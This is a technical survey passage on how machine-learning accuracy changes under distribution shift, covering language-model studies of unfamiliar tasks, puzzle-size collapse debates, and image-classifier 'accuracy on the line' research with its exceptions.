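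The cyclone experiment also illustrates how a distance can be a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. Moving a violent storm from the Pacific to the Atlantic changes the values at thousands of grid points on a weather map, while strengthening an existing storm changes only the values around it. A distance computed point by point could easily be larger for the move, even though the network handled the move better.

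## Language models tested further and further from their training data

In the image experiments, researchers knew what their networks had trained on, so they could tell how far each test departed from it. Researchers usually can't do this with a large language model, which learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Some therefore train small models on text they generate themselves. Others count how often something appears in public text and assume that common things are close to the training data and rare things are far from it.

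### Why the shift size is usually unknown

Measuring the distance between source and target data requires access to both, but developers often keep their training data secret. When McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*, they had to substitute two public text collections, C4 and the Pile, for the real training text.

It is also unclear which data count as the source. After training a model on web text, developers usually train it further on instructions and human preferences, and they train reasoning models by rewarding correct solutions. A type of question that is rare in the web text could be common in the later training.

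A test can also contain questions that a model has already seen in training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. People did better on the 2025 questions, but the models did worse. One possible explanation is that the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. If so, the 2024 test was closer to that data than its users assumed, and part of the difference between the two years is due to leaked answers.

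### Small models trained on known text

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided these problems by training models from scratch on an artificial language whose texts are strings of two to six letters. The main experiments use two operations on these strings. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPL into NCCY. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPL into PPLA. A typical problem gives the model a string and two operations to apply, and the model has to write the result of the first operation before the final answer. This intermediate string stands in for a chain of thought, the working that a language model writes before it answers.

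The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers changed the task, the length and the format separately. They counted an output as an exact match only if the intermediate string and the answer were both right. They also recorded the edit distance, the number of single-symbol changes needed to correct the output, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Test condition | Exact match | Edit distance |
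|---|---|---|
| Same operations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One known and one unknown operation | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only unknown operations | 0% | 0.30 |
| Four letters, as in training | 100% | 0 |
| Three letters | 0% | 0.22 |
| Five letters | 0% | 0.18 |
| Two letters | 0% | 0.38 |
| Six letters | 0% | 0.33 |

Exact match drops to almost zero at the smallest shift, but the edit distance keeps increasing as the shift grows, which means the outputs get worse gradually. Whether a decline looks sudden therefore depends on how researchers score the outputs, as well as on how they measure the shift.

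The zero scores on unknown operations are weak evidence about reasoning. If the training data never include the symbol for shifting, a model cannot work out what it means, and neither could a person. The new combination is a fairer test, because the training data covered both operations and every pair of them except shifting twice. The models always produced the correct intermediate string but then applied the wrong operation to it. The 0.01% of answers that were correct were luck, because rotation and shifting have the same effect on strings such as ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%.

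Models trained only on rotating and then shifting made the opposite mistake when tested on shifting and then rotating. Their intermediate strings were all wrong, but their answers were all right because the two operations give the same final result in either order, so checking only the answers would have made this shift seem harmless.

A model that failed on new operations quickly learned to handle them when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on data in which about 0.015% of the examples involved those operations.

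The team defines the discrepancy between training and test data as total variation, but that distance can't grade the conditions in the table. In every shifted condition the training and test distributions have no problems in common, so total variation is already at its maximum of 1. The team therefore needs other scores to rank the shifts. For the task, the score is

T = α × (number of new letters) + β × (number of new operations) + γ × (1 if the combination is new, otherwise 0)

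with positive weights α, β and γ. A new combination of known operations scores γ, one unknown operation raises this to β + γ, and two raise it to 2β + γ. This puts the conditions in order, but the spacing between them depends on the choice of weights. The team measures length shift by the difference in length, and format shift by how little a prompt resembles the most similar training prompt. Nothing in these definitions says how many extra letters are equivalent to one new operation.

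Zhao and colleagues also state a theorem that the chance of success falls exponentially once T passes a threshold, but their proof implies that the decline begins with the first new element. The proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor. If that factor is one half, success falls from 100% to 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The threshold in the proof is the logarithm of the in-distribution success rate divided by a positive constant. A success rate is at most 1, so its logarithm, and therefore the threshold, is never above zero.

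Zhao and colleagues found similar results at all the sizes they trained, though these models were small and may not represent large ones. They also fine-tuned two larger existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.3% on three-step ones. The team then inserted, deleted and replaced tokens in the prompts. At a noise level of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B. Each further five points of noise roughly halved the remaining accuracy, to 1.1% and 0.2% at a level of 30%. Most of the loss came in the first step, whereas accuracy on the noisy digits had barely changed over the first steps.

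This only partly answers the objection. Both models gave random answers to these problems before fine-tuning, so they learned the task from data as narrow as the small models'. Training only on four-letter strings gives a model no evidence that length can vary, while web text contains problems of many lengths. When Zhao and colleagues grouped the training strings so that effective lengths varied, the models did better on new lengths. The breadth of the training data may therefore matter more than the number of parameters. The experiment is good evidence that a narrowly trained model can fail on problems just outside its training data, but we can't use it to predict where a broadly trained model will fail.

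### Frequency as a stand-in for closeness

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied three models that the research group EleutherAI had published along with their training text, the Pile. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and asked the models to multiply and add. They then subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the numbers from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

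With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher for numbers that were frequent in the training text than for infrequent ones. It answered 88.2% of the addition questions correctly, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the infrequent numbers occurred millions of times in the training text.

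Frequency may not be the whole cause. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, and common numbers may be easier to multiply, as 10 is. The gap almost disappeared when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number.

McCoy and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing tasks of about equal difficulty. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the decoding procedure is the same for any number. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. The number of places moved can't explain why a shift of 2 was so much harder than shifts of both 1 and 3.

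Frequency in C4 was only a rough guide to accuracy. A cipher shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's actual training text may have contained a different mix of documents than C4.

They found a smaller drop in accuracy with Pig Latin, a word game that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds a syllable. Four versions of the game occur 68, 46, 26 and 8 times in the Pile. GPT-4's accuracy in translating into them rose with frequency, from 23% to 42%. Accuracy therefore less than doubled across an eightfold difference in frequency, whereas it was close to zero for the rare versions of the ciphers.

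The probability of the correct answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded one cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. So the distance from the training data varies even within a single task, because some answers resemble the training text much more than others.

Reasoning models reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step. The September 2024 version of o1-preview made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. When the researchers made some of the tasks harder, the model again did better on the common versions. For instance, it was better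 at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when all the words began with the same letter. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

The model also used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms than on the first-letter ones, though its accuracy was nearly the same. A shift can therefore increase the number of tokens a model uses before it makes the answers worse, and a test that records only accuracy will not show this. The percentages come from a September 2024 model and are not estimates for the reasoning models of 2026.

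*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares smaller models whose training text is known. They have 3.36 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens from different public collections. For each collection, the paper reports a cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode each word of a test using the collection's word frequencies. For a fixed test, the difference in cross-entropy between two collections equals the difference in Kullback-Leibler divergence, so cross-entropy measures distance in the sense defined earlier, though it ignores word order.

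| Training collection | Cross-entropy with ARC-Easy, a science test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.19 bits | 73.7% |
| DCLM | 11.55 bits | 70.2% |
| C4 | 11.65 bits | 60.8% |

Accuracy falls unevenly as the distance grows. It drops by 3.5 points over the first 0.35 bits and by 9.4 points over the next 0.10 bits. The collections also differ in the quality and content of their documents, so word frequencies may not have caused the differences in accuracy. Each collection contains at least 99.98% of the test's vocabulary, so checking only whether a word occurs in the training text would have shown almost no shift.

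### Puzzles that get bigger

The best-known claim of a sudden collapse in accuracy comes from Shojaee and colleagues, who tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

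Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to nearly zero at a size that differed between models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18.2% of eight-disc towers and almost none with nine. Near that size, the models also began to use fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test design caused much of the collapse. The River Crossing puzzle, in which a model must ferry pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also pointed out that long solutions use up the permitted output and that some models explicitly stop listing moves to save space. When he asked several models for a short program that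 solves a 15-disc tower, they almost always succeeded. But he ran only a few trials, and writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out 32,767 moves.

The output limit can't explain the whole collapse. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 discs fits within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and he acknowledges that most models failed before reaching nine. He suggests that the models stop early because they estimate the available space incorrectly. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They dropped towers of more than 12 discs and the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, but kept their conclusion because most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

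Accuracy can fall sharply as discs are added to the Tower of Hanoi, even if a model is equally reliable at every move. If the model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving the puzzle with N discs is p raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for tokens, though he thinks it is unfair to models that can adapt to their own limits.

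| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% |

In the middle column, the number of moves roughly doubles with each disc, so small errors add up quickly without any change in the model at eight discs. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since it gives the steps but doesn't reduce errors in carrying them out. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without random sampling.

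Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one Tower of Hanoi move at a time and see the new position before choosing the next. The model no longer had to write out a long solution in one go, but this did not delay the collapse. The result is evidence that output length alone does not explain the collapse, though errors could still accumulate over the moves.

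*BeyondBench* (2025) put the complexity of different tasks on a common scale and found that accuracy fell linearly with complexity for arithmetic and sorting, but suddenly for Sudoku and for placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The sudden falls came at about 0.7 × log₂(context length) reasoning steps, which would be about 12 steps for a model with a context length of 128,000 tokens, the amount of text it can handle at once. This formula includes no information about the model's training data.

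Stronger models fail at higher levels of complexity. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on nine puzzles of increasing complexity. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them up to level 5 or 6, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the original dispute, typically collapsed between levels 1 and 3 on puzzles with many constraints or planning steps. The level at which models failed also varied from puzzle to puzzle, so there is no single threshold even for puzzle size.

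### Why a bigger puzzle is not necessarily further away

As Shojaee and colleagues point out, the number of discs determines how much work a puzzle takes but does not measure how much the puzzle resembles the training text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disc towers, which take 31 moves, almost every time, but failed at the River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, but they can't check this without the training text. They use puzzle size only to compare results within one kind of puzzle.

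Other experiments show more clearly that accuracy can fall on unfamiliar tasks even when they are no more complex. Decoding a cipher with a shift of 2 takes no more work than with a shift of 3, but GPT-4's accuracy was 2% with the rarer shift of 2 and 76% with the more common shift of 3. In the artificial language of Zhao and colleagues, three-letter strings need less work than four-letter ones, but models trained only on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter ones right.

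A model can also fail without any distribution shift. Suppose it trains on many ten-disc towers and is tested on more of them. If it gets one move in a hundred wrong, it will almost never finish. A collapse at eight or ten discs therefore doesn't show that accuracy drops beyond a certain distance from the training data. To look for such a threshold, researchers would have to keep the puzzle size fixed and vary the training set. They could train one model on towers of up to five discs and another on towers of up to ten, then test both on eight. Any difference between the two would come from the training data, since both would have to make the same 255 moves.

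## Many models compared on new test sets

Most of the experiments described so far kept the model the same and changed the data. Researchers can also choose one source and one target test set and run hundreds of models on both. This shows whether a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts its out-of-distribution accuracy, which it does very closely for many pairs of test sets. Such a study covers a single shift, so it can't show how accuracy falls as the shift grows.

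### Two rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade, so the reported accuracies might have come partly from tuning models to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

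They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the old ones and matched the same keywords. The new ImageNet images came from the photo site Flickr, as before, and had a similar range of upload dates. Two graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 images according to the original instructions. For ImageNet, workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

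Every model was less accurate on the new images, by about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
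| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate L into three parts. If S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions behind them, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the effect of having tuned models to the old test images. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of the shift. The third is sampling error, which is too small in test sets of this size to explain the drops.

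Tuning to the old images would have left a recognisable pattern. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so their gains on the old images should have carried over less and less to the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The new accuracies, in per cent, closely followed these two lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

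Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points. But the distribution gap is still the most likely cause of most of the drop.

A further experiment showed that a small change in how images are chosen can create such a gap. The team assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images. All three had correct labels, but they differed in how often the workers had selected each image as an example of its class. In the set with an average selection rate of 93%, models were 2.1 points more accurate than on the original images. At 85% they were 3.2 points less accurate, and at 73% they were 11.8 points less accurate.

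But selection rate cannot be the whole explanation. The workers selected the original ImageNet images only 71% of the time, so by this measure the set with the largest drop was slightly easier than the original. Recht and colleagues could not say which features of the new images made them harder for the models. They also did not measure a distance between the old and new images, so we can't tell from their experiment whether any of the usual distances would have ranked the three sets by their drops in accuracy.

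### Lines for other shifts

Later studies found similar lines for many more models and shifts. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Seven of these were natural shifts, meaning that the test images were unmodified photographs or video frames. They fitted lines to the models with ordinary training and reported R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that a line accounts for. R² was 1.00 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set, 0.95 for ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes), 0.95 for one collection of video frames, and 0.83 for another whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

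Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and extended the comparison to other kinds of data.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
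| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at other sites (models pretrained on ImageNet) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at other sites (models without pretraining) | 63 | 0.536 |

Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same lines as neural networks. When Miller and colleagues changed a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data (from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set), the model moved along the same line.

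A line with a high R² can still mispredict a model's accuracy by enough to matter. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, re-examined 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. An ordinary straight line had an R² of 0.988, but one model was 4.4 points away from it. An error of four points barely lowers R² when the original accuracies range from 21% to 83%, as they did here, but it matters a great deal to a developer choosing between two models with accuracies of 80% and 82%.

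### The probit scale

A straight line between two percentages can't hold over the whole range. If a model had 40% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images, the formula above would give it −5% on the new ones. Researchers therefore usually convert both accuracies to the probit scale before fitting the line. The probit of an accuracy a is Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard normal curve that has a share a of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The relation is then

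Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + intercept

For the 66 ImageNet models, this raised R² to 0.998 and reduced the largest error from 4.4 points to 1 point.

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the intercept is zero. A model with 90% accuracy on the source has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, or an accuracy of about 81.5%. A model with 97.7% accuracy on the source has a probit of 2, which becomes 1.4, or about 91.9%. Under the same shift, the first model loses 8.5 points and the second loses 5.8. However, the second model's error rate grows by a larger factor, more than tripling while the first model's does not quite double.

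### Why the accuracies line up

Recht and colleagues suggested a simple model that produces such lines. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is more likely to be right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill for every test set, so the accuracies on any two test sets are linear functions of each other. Suppose σ is 1 for both and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A classifier that scores 70% on the old images then scores 56.8% on the new ones, one that scores 90% drops to 82.3%, and one that scores 97.7% drops to 95.0%. This would explain why better models lose fewer points. Recht and colleagues do not claim that it is the true explanation,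 and nobody can determine an image's difficulty from its pixels.

Miller and colleagues derived a line from a model of the data instead. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. The shift moves the first centre to αμ + βΔ and the second to its mirror image, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. Here α, β and γ are fixed numbers and Δ is a random direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 has a source accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ), and its target accuracy is

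Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ))

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. This leaves a line on the probit scale with a slope of α/γ and no intercept. The slope of 0.7 in the worked example matches the team's simulation, which used d = 100,000, α = 0.7 and γ = 1. Nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the line in that simulation, though the proof covers only linear classifiers.

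The same formula shows why the size of a shift does not determine the line. If the centres lie 2σ from the midpoint, the best classifier has an accuracy of 97.7%. A shift that moves each centre 0.6σ towards the midpoint (α = 0.7) lowers accuracy to 91.9%. If the shift moves each centre 6σ in a random direction in 100,000 dimensions, the theorem of Miller and colleagues implies that, with 95% probability, accuracy changes by no more than about 0.3 points. The second shift moves the centres ten times as far and has a much larger Wasserstein distance, but the loss is at most a small fraction of the loss from the first.

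Mania and Sra argue, without assuming normal distributions, that accuracies line up because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each is right about every image that a weaker one gets right. All three are right about 60% of the images, only the better two are right about another 10%, and only the best is right about a further 10%. If these shares become 50%, 8% and 8% on a new test set, the accuracies are 50%, 58% and 66%, which lie on a straight line when plotted against the original accuracies. If the shares become 50%, 40% and 0%, the accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two.

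The argument thus requires that a stronger model be right about nearly everything a weaker one gets right, and that the shift not be large, meaning that it does not change the shares of such groups of images by very different factors. Both conditions roughly hold for ImageNet and its rebuilt test set. For any two of the 66 models, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, and for three quarters of the pairs, on fewer than 5%. The groups shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, apart from an allowance of less than one point. With these figures and an overlap of 5%, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must all lie within 4.2 points of some line.

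This argument measures the size of a shift only by the groups that the models' own mistakes define. As Mania and Sra point out, two distributions can therefore be close by this measure and far apart in total variation or Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because the groups depend on the models' mistakes, checking the condition requires correct labels for the target data. The condition is also stricter than necessary. Between CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, some small groups grew by as much as 170%, which makes the guarantee nearly useless, yet the accuracies still lie very close to a line.

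### What the line can predict

Once researchers know the line for a particular shift, they can predict a model's accuracy drop from its source accuracy. This prediction is much more precise than any based on a distance in the experiments so far, but it doesn't use a distance. In these studies, researchers fitted each line to models whose target accuracy they had already measured. None of them derived a slope or an intercept from the size of a shift.

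This limits how much the line would help the hospital in the opening example. To fit the line, the hospital would have to run several networks on X-rays with confirmed diagnoses from its own patients. With those diagnoses, it could directly measure the accuracy of the network it wants to use. The line is more useful for judging later networks without testing each one on the target data. Some methods also try to estimate the line without labels, from how often pairs of models agree.

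### Shifts without a clear line

Miller and colleagues found that under some shifts, a model's accuracy on the source data was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the target data. In one case, the models classified tissue images from breast cancer patients, and the target images came from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the source images had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

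Gaussian noise, which Li and colleagues added to digits, also gave a poor fit on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian theory suggests that this is because the noise alters the covariance of the data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, but the noise changes every pixel independently. The theory implies that a line should reappear if the noise has the same covariance as the photographs. When Miller and colleagues tested this, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports the theory fairly strongly, because they made the prediction before creating the new shift.

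A line can also bend when the test images are selected for a particular model's mistakes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 classified almost none of these images correctly, while accuracy rose steeply among models above that level. Two line segments that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy fit the data much better than a single line.

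### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

Many datasets contain shortcuts. If most of the cats in a training set are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors, a network can do well by recognising the background. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts that make such a shortcut less useful. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets. About 90% of the training images came from a majority group, such as indoor cats and outdoor dogs, and 10% came from a minority group. Each group made up half of the target data.

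The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority, and the points formed a curve that they call a moon shape. The curve was most pronounced in the three datasets with a shortcut, and strengthening the shortcut made it more pronounced. It was slight in the other three datasets, where the minority was rare but there was no shortcut. In some parts of the range, models that were better on the majority were consistently worse on the minority.

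This can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy on the majority and 40% on the minority, and another has 97% and 30%. The second model is slightly better on the source, which has a 90:10 mix (90.3% against 89.5%), but worse on the target (63.5% against 67.5%). A developer who picked the model with the higher source accuracy would lose four points of accuracy on the target.

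Combining groups into one figure can hide such a failure. Suppose 80% of the target images belong to a group on which accuracy rises from 80% to 90% as models improve on the source, and the other 20% belong to a group on which it falls from 60% to 45%. Overall target accuracy then rises from 76% to 81%, so a plot of it would show steady improvement even though the better models fail more often on a fifth of the images. If these images came from one group of patients, the straight line would hide the rising error rate for the people at most risk.

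Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report that such reversals occur in several real datasets and not only in theoretical worst cases. They also point out that many studies select models by source accuracy, as is commonly recommended. If the relation is inverse, this discards the models that would have done best on the target, and researchers can't see the reversal in the models that remain. Some of the evidence for straight lines may therefore come from studies that excluded the exceptions before testing for them.

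Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) coloured the MNIST digits so that colour partly predicted the label, which was whether the digit was below five. They made some labels wrong at random and trained networks until the networks fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the target data, the labels were right and colour was less informative. Source and target accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

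A network can fit a wrong label only by relying on details unrelated to the class. Relying on these details does little harm on the source but can cause errors when the shift changes them. In a simulation with linear classifiers and noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region partly predicted the label. The reversal appeared when they applied label noise with a probability of one half and the networks fitted all of it. The relation was positive without noise, and positive but weaker when they stopped training early or otherwise kept the networks from memorising the noise. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but it doesn't show that reversals are common, because few real datasets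 have so many wrong labels.

### A line made by models that ignore their input

A high R² can also come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks and other classifiers on data from California to predict whether working adults earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from four other US states and Puerto Rico. They turned each person's record into a sentence and used a language model to convert the sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifiers took as input.

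Many of the classifiers collapsed, meaning they gave the same answer for everyone. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% did. A classifier that always answers "below $50,000" has an accuracy equal to the share of people who earn less than that, so all such classifiers land on the same point of the plot. Because low incomes are common in the Puerto Rican data, these classifiers even appeared to be among the most accurate there.

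A simple calculation shows how this can create a line. Suppose 40 of 100 models have accuracies scattered around 80% on the source and 70% on the target, with a standard deviation of 2 points each and no relation between the two. The other 60 have collapsed and score 60% on the source and 85% on the target. A line through all 100 has an R² of about 0.96, although source accuracy doesn't help rank the 40 models that work. Plotting the F1 score, which takes account of how well a model finds each class, exposed part of the problem, but Mattioli and colleagues still found spurious correlations with it. Plotting the individual models and counting how often each one predicts each class is a better safeguard than R² alone.

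### Models trained on more data

If all models stayed on the line, the only way to improve target accuracy would be to improve source accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model f is above or below the line, which they call its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = target accuracy of f − target accuracy that the line gives for f's source accuracy

A model can be above the line without being accurate. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels were 6.7 points above the line on average. But among ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points. The networks were above the line because they had lost even more accuracy on ordinary frames.

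Only training on larger and more varied data raised models above the line on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. On the four shifts between datasets, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one was 1.1 points above the line and the other was 0.2 points below.

OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known exception. Mania and Sra, writing shortly after its release, described it as the only model with improved robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. They suspected that it makes different mistakes from earlier models, which would violate the first condition of their argument, but they did not test this. Training on 400 million captioned images may also have taught CLIP to classify kinds of images that ImageNet models get wrong.

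Miller and colleagues found a smaller effect on CIFAR-10. They tested two CLIP models without training them on CIFAR-10, by giving them descriptions of the ten classes. Both models were slightly above the usual line for the rebuilt test set. ImageNet networks used without further training were higher still and formed their own line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were on the usual line. Fine-tuned networks also stayed on the line for satellite images but formed a separate line for wildlife camera images. A developer therefore can't assume that a line fitted to one group of models applies to a pretrained model.

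The meaning of source accuracy is also less clear for such models. CIFAR-10 is not drawn from CLIP's training distribution, so both axes of the plot measure accuracy under some shift.

### Copies of the same network

Networks with the same design and training data still differ a little, because training starts from random weights and presents the examples in a random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked whether some copies are really better or just lucky on a particular test set. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and split the test images in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half, so nearly all of their advantage on the first half was luck.

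Jordan estimated the variance in the copies' accuracy on the whole distribution that the test set was drawn from. He took the variance of their accuracies on the test set, subtracted the part that would arise if a copy's errors on different images were independent, and applied a small correction. He used this method on 1,000 copies of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

| Test data | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
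|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.071 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of the same classes) | 0.257 points |

The copies are almost equally accurate on new photographs of the original kind, but their accuracy varies more than seven times as much on sketches. Among 50 copies, some pair will typically differ by more than a percentage point in true accuracy on sketches. Jordan also found larger variation on two other shifted test sets, and he does not know the cause.

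A difference of one point is small compared with the drops of 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The spread can be much larger under other shifts, as it was for the noisy digits of Li and colleagues, though their networks also differed in their settings. Source accuracy hardly differs between the copies, so developers would need labelled target data to find out which one is better.

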